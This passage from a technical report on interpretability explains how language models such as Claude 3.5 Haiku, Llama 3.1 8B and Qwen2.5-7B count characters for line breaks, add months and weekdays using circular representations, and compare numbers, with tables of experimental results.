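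This is much stronger evidence about a computation than the curve alone. The researchers read the offsets from the weights, then found that the heads' attention on actual text peaked at different distances, as expected from the offsets. After finding one boundary head, they had also correctly predicted that the model would need others to produce a curved output. Their interventions changed the quantities going into the comparison and coming out of it but not the alignment itself, so they did not test whether altering an offset would make the model break lines earlier or later.

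### Whether the next word fits

Features for the distance to the boundary appear about a third of the way through the model and are active regardless of the next word. Later features also depend on the likely next word. Some are active only when that word is too long for the line, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word will just fit, and they lower that probability. On the aluminum prompt, a feature that raises the probability of a newline had more influence on the output than any other feature in the graph.

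The researchers took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them by the number of characters remaining in the line, i, and separately by the length of the next token, j. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and were only slightly curved. If we simplify each to a straight axis, their sum is the point (i, j). The word fits when i − j is at least zero, so a straight line separates the points where it fits from those where it doesn't. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the activations would encode only i + j, and a 3-letter word with 8 characters remaining would be indistinguishable from an 8-letter word with 3 remaining.

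A plane fitted to these averages separated newlines from other tokens in real text with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen newline case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is below 1 partly because the model is uncertain about the next word, while the researchers used the word that actually followed as the label.

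The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the boundary heads. It shows that a simple readout of this geometry would be enough for the decision, but the researchers did not trace the weights that read it. Perpendicular subspaces are also not required, since a model could encode the two quantities along one line with opposite signs and obtain i − j directly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the full mechanism must be more complicated, because the next word may consist of several tokens or be one of several candidates of different lengths. They found evidence against one general solution, in which the model would shift probability to the newline from every word too long to fit. When they stripped the newlines from a prompt, the predicted probabilities at the end of a line changed in ways inconsistent with this solution.

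### How attention heads count characters

The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers, which affected it about four times as much as the MLP neurons did. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

The heads attend to the last newline by default. In the simplest version of the method, each token since the newline receives a small fixed share of a head's attention, and the newline receives the rest. If the head copies a vector proportional to each token's length, its output is proportional to the number of characters in the line. With a share of 0.02 per token, ten tokens of four characters each give 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 along a single direction. At that share, the method stops working after 50 tokens because the newline's share of attention has fallen to zero.

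One attention head in Haiku attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight. While it attends to the newline, it outputs an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it starts from an estimate of about 40 characters, roughly the length of eight average tokens, and lowers it if the tokens it attends to are short or raises it if they are long. Other heads switch at different distances from the newline, so the heads divide the line among them.

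This division of labour also explains the curve. The output of each first-layer head moves along a nearly straight line. Because the outputs move at different points in the text, their sum changes direction as the line of text gets longer. Second-layer heads combine this curve with token lengths again to sharpen the estimate. The ringing becomes more pronounced as the estimate sharpens, which is what we would expect from the packing argument.

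The researchers worked out in less detail how the model computes the line width. A partly different set of heads seems to count the characters between newlines in a similar way, but it is unclear how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest, or an average that favours recent lines. The researchers also did not study how the model handles documents whose line width changes.

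### Strings that disrupt the count

If these heads find the start of a line by attending to the newline, attending to anything else should disrupt the count. The researchers found that, on ordinary text, some of the heads also attend to the string "@@". In git diffs, which list changes between versions of a file, this string marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count.

The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the newline and the inserted string, and the model no longer correctly predicted a newline. The researchers then tried 180 different two-character strings in the same places. Most only moderately reduced the probability of a newline, which was originally 0.79. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters such as ">>" and "}}". Strings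 that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

This correlation could also arise because code symbols in the middle of prose change the kind of document the model predicts, and therefore the probability of a newline, without affecting the count. A further test supports the counting explanation. When the model had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text, inserting "@@" into one could change its answer. But if the part after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative, as expected if the count restarts at "@@".

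### Features and geometry as dual descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features' activities give an approximate position on the curve, and the curve shows what the features have in common. Computations can also be described both ways. For example, a boundary head can be described by a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, or geometrically, as sliding one curve along another.

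With ten features for each quantity, describing a head through features would take a table of 100 interactions, whereas the geometric description needs little more than an offset. The researchers call the extra effort of describing a model through features, while missing the larger structure, a "complexity tax". To write the geometric description, however, they had to know that the variable was a count and be able to label every token with it. For the more semantic parts of the task, such as choosing "aluminum", they relied on features alone.

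How well the duality holds depends on the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the possibility that autoencoders use ever more features to cover a manifold, leaving fewer for rarer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of this for character counts. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line provides a fixed anchor. However, the researchers found some splitting by line width, including three features that covered roughly the same counts but responded differently to short and long lines.

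The duality is harder to use when an autoencoder spreads a manifold over many overlapping features, as Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The two descriptions may still be equivalent in principle, but a researcher who starts from the features must first find the right group of them.

### The curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so reproductions in open models matter. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often models predicted newlines where they belonged, and fitted linear probes to predict the character count.

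| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |

The average activations formed smooth, ordered curves in the models that did the task well, and autoencoder features again covered limited ranges of counts. The count was easiest to decode somewhat later than in Haiku, and the curves needed fewer dimensions. The largest GPT-2 scored 19.7%, far below the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone did not determine success. T-Tech suggests that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

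The count was slightly easier to decode from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but that model correctly predicted little more than half as many newlines as the larger one. The smaller model probably has trouble using the count or finding the line width, rather than representing the count.

Wrapping all the text at one width also limits what the probes can show. Every line has a limit of 150 characters, so the character count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150. A probe that predicts one predicts the other equally well. The Haiku study avoided this by varying the width.

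Todd and colleagues added an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a curve to text of the same width, and three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance in the averages. Removing those three directions at layer 5 raised the average error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, and also raised the error at the other widths they tested. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses something in that subspace to place newlines.

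They also defined a helix with three probes, one for the count and two for its sine and cosine. Removing the probes' directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The count could be read from these directions, but the model evidently did not depend on them much. The researchers had copied the improved helix described earlier into these same directions, which may help explain why doing so hardly reduced the model's errors.

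Calling the curve a "helix" may also be misleading. Both teams found that it makes one turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the width of the text. When Todd and colleagues extended the counts to 300, the curve did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 0.69 to 0.18. The period may reflect the range of counts the teams sampled more than any cycle in the model.

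These reproductions cover only the curve, not how attention heads align it with another curve. Bassi and Tomar measured twisting in Gemma and Qwen models, but their score uses only a head's query weights. It can therefore show that a head rearranges a curve, but not that the rearranged curve matches one on the key side.

The closest match to the boundary heads comes from a much larger model and a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They copied activations at the token just after the number from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. Copying them between about layers 4 and 18 made the model favour the final word at the shorter length. Copying them after layer 18 had almost no effect,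 which suggested that heads in that layer had already read the target length.

Three heads in layer 18 attended strongly to that token. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads. The same heads also used lengths that the prompt did not state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would have the same length. Replacing the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from shorter strings made the model end the third string at about the shorter length.

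For these strings, the heads' keys for the target length and their queries for the current position lay on similar curves. In two of the heads, the query for each position was most similar to the key for a length about equal to that position. In the third, which is active earlier, queries matched keys for longer lengths. The similarities also showed ringing. The result supports the idea that different models learn the same way of comparing a position with a target, although two of the study's three authors also worked on the Haiku study. The patching shows that the target length matters, but the evidence for the alignment comes from comparing keys and queries, not from intervening on the match itself.

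Dunefsky and colleagues then built a probe from the output of layer 18's attention to detect when a sequence is near its end, and ran it on ordinary text. It responded near the ends of tweets in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells, and while the model processed haiku. They selected these examples by hand from passages where the probe was most active. The examples suggest that the heads count down in many settings, but the researchers did not intervene in each setting to check that the model relied on the heads.

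## How Llama 3.1 8B adds months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months on a circle, which wrongly suggests that it gets the answer by moving halfway round that circle. It does use circles for the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other numbers that suit decimal arithmetic, not 12. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, computed with the curves that researchers could see.

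### A hint from the model's errors

The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock. They combined every starting point with every step up to two full cycles, which makes 288 questions about months. For comparison, they gave it plain additions of numbers from 1 to 100.

Llama 3.1 8B made far more mistakes when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in four months after November. If the model rotated a circle, this problem would be no harder than four months after January.

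| Task | Accuracy within the cycle | Accuracy past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair because questions that pass the end of the cycle also tend to involve larger steps. If we count only month questions with steps of up to 12, the published figures imply that the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year and 52 of the 78 (67%) that pass December. The gap is smaller but still large, which suggests that January is a starting point for the model, even though a circle has no starting point.

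### Locating the addition

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model combines the month with the step. At the final token of the question, they searched each layer for separate subspaces for the starting point, the step and the answer. The searches, trained separately for each of the four tasks, all pointed to the MLP neurons in layer 18. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of questions, just before and just after those neurons.

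| Task | Starting point, before | Step, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Before the MLP, the researchers could replace the starting month without changing the step, and the model would answer the new question. After the MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points. By then the model had already combined the month with the step. In plain addition the two inputs were harder to separate, and the researchers suggest that the model has partly combined them before layer 18.

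DAS can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, but patching whole activations, which requires no training, supports its results here. When the researchers copied the entire final-token activation at layer 15 from one weekday question to another, the model combined the first question's step with the second question's starting day 81% of the time. Copying the activation at about layer 18 or later transferred the first question's answer.

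The researchers then looked for the circles in these places by fitting a circle within the top five principal components, as Engels and colleagues had done. They found the circle across the layers at the token that names the starting month or day. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

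The missing circle alone is weak evidence, because a low-variance circle can be absent from the top components, as it was in Mistral. A better test is to look for information in the layer 18 activation that a circle of months could not encode.

### Exchanging sums between tasks

On a circle of months, sums of 3 and 15 have the same position because both mean March, whereas a representation of the sum itself would distinguish them. To test whether the model has such a representation, the researchers swapped activations between calendar questions and plain additions, using the answer subspaces of both tasks together.

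Researchers first copied the activation from an addition such as "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model represents both answers as numbers at layer 18, later layers should turn the 14 into February, regardless of the question's original answer. Copying the activation at that layer produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

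The reverse patch gives stronger evidence. Copying the activation from "six months after August" into an addition should make the model output 14, the sum of 8 and 6. Over 60% of the patches from month questions produced the sum, or the sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums led to different numbers, such as 9 and 21 for September. A model that had rotated a twelve-month circle would no longer distinguish those sums by this point.

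The patches also showed that the model often computes the correct sum even when it names the wrong month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its activation from that question into an addition problem can produce the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions it had answered incorrectly, 63% of patches recovered the correct sum. Many of its mistakes must therefore come from converting the sum into a month. Consistent with this, its accuracy on months is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums in the second cycle of twelve and 31% for sums in the third.

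The extra 100 may come from the addition prompt that receives the patch. Sums in calendar questions are small, so the model may not represent a hundreds digit for them, and the addition prompt may supply one. Representing numbers as positions on circles would make 14 and 114 easy to confuse, because the periods the researchers later found all divide 100, so both numbers have the same position on every circle.

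### Six plus eight on several circles

To find the circles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The evidence was strongest for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, the sums before wrapping around also lay on circles with these periods.

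Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same research, works through the example 6 + 8. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360n/T degrees. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum, which identifies the sum's remainder when divided by T. The table shows Goodfire's three circles and one larger circle.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Remainder |
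|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The three small circles determine only the last digit, which leaves 4, 14, 24 and 34 as candidates (April, February, December and October). The circle of period 20 narrows these to 14 and 34, and a circle with a longer period can separate those two.

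One circle of period 100 could represent every number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 17 into 16 or 18. On the circle of period 2, 17 is on the opposite side from both 16 and 18. Circles with long periods give the approximate size of the answer, and those with short periods make it precise.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers chose a target sum n′ and moved the activation to the angle 360n′/T on several circles at once. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so moving the activation to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, probability shifted to the intended answer in all four tasks, even though the probes were trained only on plain addition.

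However, the researchers used a large intervention, placing the new point at ten times the original distance from the centre of each circle. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Results also varied between prompts. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, but steering "three months after January" largely failed.

Some other part of the activation probably still carries the original sum, and a small change on the probes' circles cannot override it. Todd and colleagues' copying experiment also suggests this, since cleaner circles hardly helped the original model. The two-way patches are stronger evidence for sums than the steering is, because they insert values the model itself produced.

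For months and weekdays, the answer subspace found by DAS overlaps substantially only with the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Those circles cannot distinguish a sum of 4 (April) from a sum of 14 (February), yet patches from months into addition usually transferred the whole sum, including the tens digit. The researchers also used periods 20 and 50 when they steered months, but it is still unclear how much the model relies on those circles and how much on some other representation of the sum's size.

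Weekdays raise a different difficulty because they have no agreed numbering. When the researchers copied weekday activations into additions, the results suggested that Monday counts as 5. But steering worked best when they numbered Saturday as 0, which they say they cannot explain well. The two numberings may be compatible. For weekdays, they steered only on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, where the targets 0 to 6 have the same positions as 10 to 16. If Monday is 5, sums of 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday, the same order that worked best in steering.

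### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers next asked which MLP neurons in layer 18 write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in the answer subspace found by DAS, whose directions are the columns of R:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

With a score threshold of 0.4, chosen by eye, only 28 neurons qualified for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

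The next table shows accuracy after interventions on these neurons. The calendar rows cover steps of up to one cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 active in layer 18's MLP | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
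| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of the layer's effect on all four tasks, and setting them to zero also reduced accuracy on reworded questions. Without them, the model still answered 37% of the month questions correctly, over four times the rate expected by chance, so other components must contribute. The experiment in the second column left the attention heads and all the other layers intact, so its results do not show that 28 neurons can add by themselves. Most of the errors it introduced on the addition task occur when both numbers are large. The researchers infer that their threshold probably excluded some neurons with large periods.

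Reversing the signs does more damage than removing the neurons. A reversed vector points to the opposite side of the circle, so the neurons push the model toward a wrong answer instead of contributing nothing.

The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron whose activity repeats every 5 numbers writes to the plane of the period-5 circle. Different groups write in perpendicular directions. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activity, add up to a vector that points approximately to the correct remainder. This links the circles to specific weights, which the probes and patches could not do.

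Llama's gated neurons are well suited to this job, because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the step leaves a remainder of 1. Seventeen of the 28 neurons divide the inputs like this for hours. In an idealised version, each reading is a cosine, with α for the angle of the starting hour and β for the angle of the step. The neuron then computes

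cos α cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β)

The first term depends on the sum, as required. The second depends on the difference, but a group of neurons with suitable phases can cancel it. This division does not describe plain addition, where both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers.

One could also read the period-5 neuron as an entry in a lookup table, since it responds to one pair of remainders. But a table with one neuron for each pair would need 25 neurons for period 5, and the researchers found six. Those six must produce the answers together, as they would if they were adding angles. Testing the model on whole-number questions cannot show whether they add angles or implement a compressed table.

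Zeroing the two neurons with period 2 tests the role of the small circles. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when both are even. When the researchers set only these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity, so the model's output was still approximately right.

### The Clock and the bag of heuristics

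Two earlier studies of arithmetic in language models reached conclusions that look incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that models add with the Clock algorithm, adding angles as the small networks do. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and ungated neurons. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into logits. To check the neurons' role, the researchers modelled the input to each of 4,587 important neurons as a combination of linear and cosine functions of a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted ones,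 and all other neurons' activity with its average, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

GPT-J's mistakes also look periodic. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. The readout is the more likely cause, because a strong signal with period 10 also supports the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer. Failure to carry a digit is a less likely cause, because errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

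They also offer a reason to use circles for simple addition. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along it. For sums up to 100, GPT-J itself is right over 80% of the time, but this method was right less than 20% of the time, because even a small error in position is enough to give a neighbouring number instead of the correct one.

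Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The helix for the sum also fit less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspected that the model's gated neurons supported a modified algorithm. The 28 neurons account for much of this step in Llama, and gating does appear to matter.

Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations, mainly in Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that a few attention heads copy the inputs to the final token, where MLPs produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer at that token from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, and Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers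 in that range. Others respond when an input is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number.

By their criteria, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. They propose that each rule adds a little to the right answer's logit and that the sum determines the model's answer. Questions the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than questions it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

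The observations are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as following a remainder rule or as part of a circle with period 2. The studies also cover different sets of layers. The 28 neurons are all in layer 18, while Nikankin and colleagues examined the top neurons in 16 layers, including later ones that turn a sum into a token. Range and remainder rules may describe that conversion well.

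Nikankin and colleagues describe the model's arithmetic heuristics as unrelated and regard Fourier features as "only a partial view". That description fits layer 18 poorly. Its neurons form groups whose outputs give the right remainder only when combined. The same neurons also help when the answer is "February", so they cannot simply be promoting the token "14" and must be writing a number that later layers can use in several ways. In Llama, at least the central step of addition is better described as an organised calculation than as a bag of rules. Settling what the rest of the network does would take the same kind of analysis in the later layers.

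How the model converts 14 to February remains unexplained. Feucht and colleagues showed that the conversion happens after layer 18 but did not trace the components responsible. The model seems unlikely to use a general procedure for taking remainders, because it does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24. Its accuracy falls for larger sums, which would fit a set of learned associations between numbers and months, with weaker ones for numbers it rarely uses. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. The model might use a different mechanism for questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?"

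### Computing at layer 18, steering at layer 28

Wurgaft and colleagues steered this model on the same kind of weekday and month questions, but at layer 28. By then, the model has finished the addition and converted the sum, and the circle for the answer has formed. The smooth transitions they observed don't show how the model computed the day, because the addition took place at layer 18, where the circle was not yet visible.

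At layer 28, Llama represents the days of the week in a circle, and intervening on that circle changes the answer in the expected order. It would be a mistake to conclude from these results alone that Llama calculates with days by moving around the circle, because the geometry that controls an answer need not be the geometry that produced it.

The two layers require different maps. At layer 28, each month has one region, and December is next to January. At layer 18, an activation's position depends on the sum. Sums of 9, 21 and 33 all give September, but they lie at 324, 36 and 108 degrees on the circle of period 10. Averaging activations by correct answer, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, could merge these positions and blur the circles the model uses. To find the circles, a researcher has to group the activations by sum, and so must already suspect that the model computes a sum.

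Steering the input tests the circular account more directly. If the model added days by rotating the starting day around the week, moving that day partway towards the next should move the answer partway too. Gupta and colleagues steered the weekday token at layer 2 and measured the effect near the output. The response changed little near each day and rapidly between days, and these steps became sharper through the layers. They found the same pattern with the weekday questions from the layer 28 steering experiment, where the response had been smoother.

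We would expect steps if the model first identifies the day and then looks up its number. Early layers could also produce steps by rounding the position to the nearest day and passing the result to a rotation, so the steps do not prove that the model uses a lookup. But together with the sums recovered by patching, they make it unlikely that Llama adds on the weekday circle.

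## How models compare two numbers

Comparing two numbers is simpler than adding them because it involves no carrying or remainders. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the activations for numbers lie on a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues found that the model compares numbers along straight directions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, compares a character count with a line width by aligning two curves.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

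In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that GPT-2 small's representations of numbers were arranged in order, but they could not show that the model used this arrangement to compare numbers. They tested the model on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid years.

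To trace the computation, they changed the start year to 1701 along chosen paths through the network and kept the real one elsewhere. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the final token, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the logits of later years. When only these paths received the real start year, the margin was still 72.7 points.

PCA of the MLPs' inputs showed the start years in order along a curve, but removing those PCA dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. Erasing the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the margin only to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues therefore could not establish that the geometry was causal. The circuit might work as a lookup table, in which the heads identify the start year and the MLPs promote a memorised set of later years.

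A neuron always writes the same output vector, scaled up or down, so it favours the same end years whatever the start year is. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because the cutoff has to move with the start year. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 produced a rough version when their outputs were added together. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later found the computation similarly split across features in a trained dictionary. One feature was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30.

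Larger models gave clearer causal evidence. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked three models whether one person was born before another. They used regression to find a direction for birth year and added it to the activation at the second name. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the effect disappeared at around layer 16, which suggests the model had finished the comparison by then. The experiment did not show how the model made the comparison.

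### How Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger number

Hindupur and colleagues worked out most of the steps a model takes to answer a simpler question, which of two numbers is larger. Their prompt gives one example and then ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

In one illustration, they copy activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10. The model then answers 3, not 60. The copied activations must carry the position of the larger number and not its value, which the model looks up later. The algorithm they propose for finding the position has five steps:

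1. At the first number's token, the residual stream's component along a direction u rises with the number.
2. One attention head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever their values, and writes the first number along a direction v1.
3. The second number already lies along another direction, v2. The stream at its token therefore contains x = v1 f1(y1) + v2 f2(y2), where y1 and y2 are the numbers and f1 and f2 rise with them.
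4. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane that v1 and v2 span. Some of them compare the numbers within a region, and others only indicate that the numbers fall there.
5. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that holds over the whole range. They write the outcome along a single direction.

Suppose f1 and f2 are both base-10 logarithms. The pair 12 and 25 is then at (1.08, 1.40), and the model answers 25 because the second coordinate is larger. Replacing the first coordinate with the one for 60 moves the point to (1.78, 1.40), across the line where the coordinates are equal. The first coordinate is now larger, so the model should look up the number in the first position and answer 12.

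The next table shows how often patches produced the predicted answer, judged by its first digit. In each test, the two prompts differed in only one of the numbers.

| What the researchers replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stream at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | not tested |
| Direction u at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | not tested |
| v1, in the attention head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
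| v2, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| v1 and v2 separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane of v1 and v2, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole stream at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One direction at the second number, layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane provides the strongest evidence. Replacing its two dimensions, out of 3,584, worked almost as well as replacing the whole stream at the same place. DAS can exaggerate a direction's effect, but the whole-stream result gives a standard for judging the plane's effect. The researchers also found v2 with PCA, without training it to change the answer.

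The evidence for u is weaker. They found u with DAS, and changing it changed the answer 94% of the time at a place where replacing the whole stream changed it only 7% of the time. By the safeguard that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, this gap is a reason to doubt that the first number normally has its effect through u alone. Wrong last digits do not explain the gap, because the scores in the table accept any answer with the right first digit. Replacing the whole stream can cause such errors by bringing in digits from the other prompt. For example, a patch from a prompt with 96 into one with 20 produced 26.

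To find the neurons, the researchers estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 contributed to the effect of patching the plane. Twelve ranked in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. Holding these twelve at their unpatched values made patches of the plane much less effective. The researchers claim only that the parts they found are enough to change the answer, and note that the model may also reach the answer in other ways.

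A straight line across the plane can separate the two possible answers, so it is less clear why the neurons divide the plane into regions. Hindupur and colleagues attribute the regions to the neurons' gates, which make each neuron respond most strongly in one part of the plane.

The patches also did not test comparisons between close numbers. The numbers in each pair differed by more than 10 and began with different digits, so that a change in the answer would show in its first token. A model that compared only the tens digits could pass many of the same tests. The model answers correctly for 47 and 48, but the patches do not show that it uses the same plane for that comparison.

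### Three numbers

The method extends to three numbers with an extra step. At each number after the first, the model stores a flag for whether that number is the largest so far. For 30, 70 and 50, the flag is on at 70 and off at 50. To set the last flag, attention heads copy the first two numbers to the position of the third, where the model encodes all three along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 again make local comparisons and combine them.

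At the final token, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum. Two principal components of the residual stream there encode the answer, and patching only these two had the same effect as patching the whole stream. How the head finds this position is unknown, but Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may search backwards for the most recent number whose flag is on.

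The evidence for this part of the account is weaker. Patches at the third number rarely changed the answer when the first or second number differed, so the researchers measured shifts in the logits instead. Changing the second number had little effect at the third number's position, because the model had already compared the first two numbers.

### Numbers in other notations and with units

Models are much less reliable when the two numbers are written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, although they could compare numbers in the same notation perfectly. A linear classifier on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

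The linear classifier's accuracy does not show that the models compared the numbers internally. If both numbers lie along separate straight directions at one token, as they do in Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier can make the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for four of the seven models, where the classifier stayed more accurate for close numbers than a comparison based on a linear estimate of the numbers' ratio.

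Units cause a different kind of error. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm is larger than 1.2 m. A model could convert both quantities to one scale and compare them, or it could weigh the number and the unit as separate cues. In this example the cues disagree, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

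When Qwen3-4B compared two lengths, the true difference between them, on a logarithmic scale, explained 69% of the variance in its preference. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 82% on their own. When the lengths were close, the true difference explained only 2%, while the two cues explained 76%. Intervening on the subspaces for these cues also shifted the model's answers more effectively than intervening on the alternatives. The clean comparison in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore depend on comparing numbers without units.

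### A line for order and the rest for identity

If a model compares numbers along a line, the rest of the curve may serve another purpose. We can examine this exactly in the running-maximum model that Hindupur and colleagues trained, described at the start of the report, because its attention scores are simply dot products of the numbers' embeddings.

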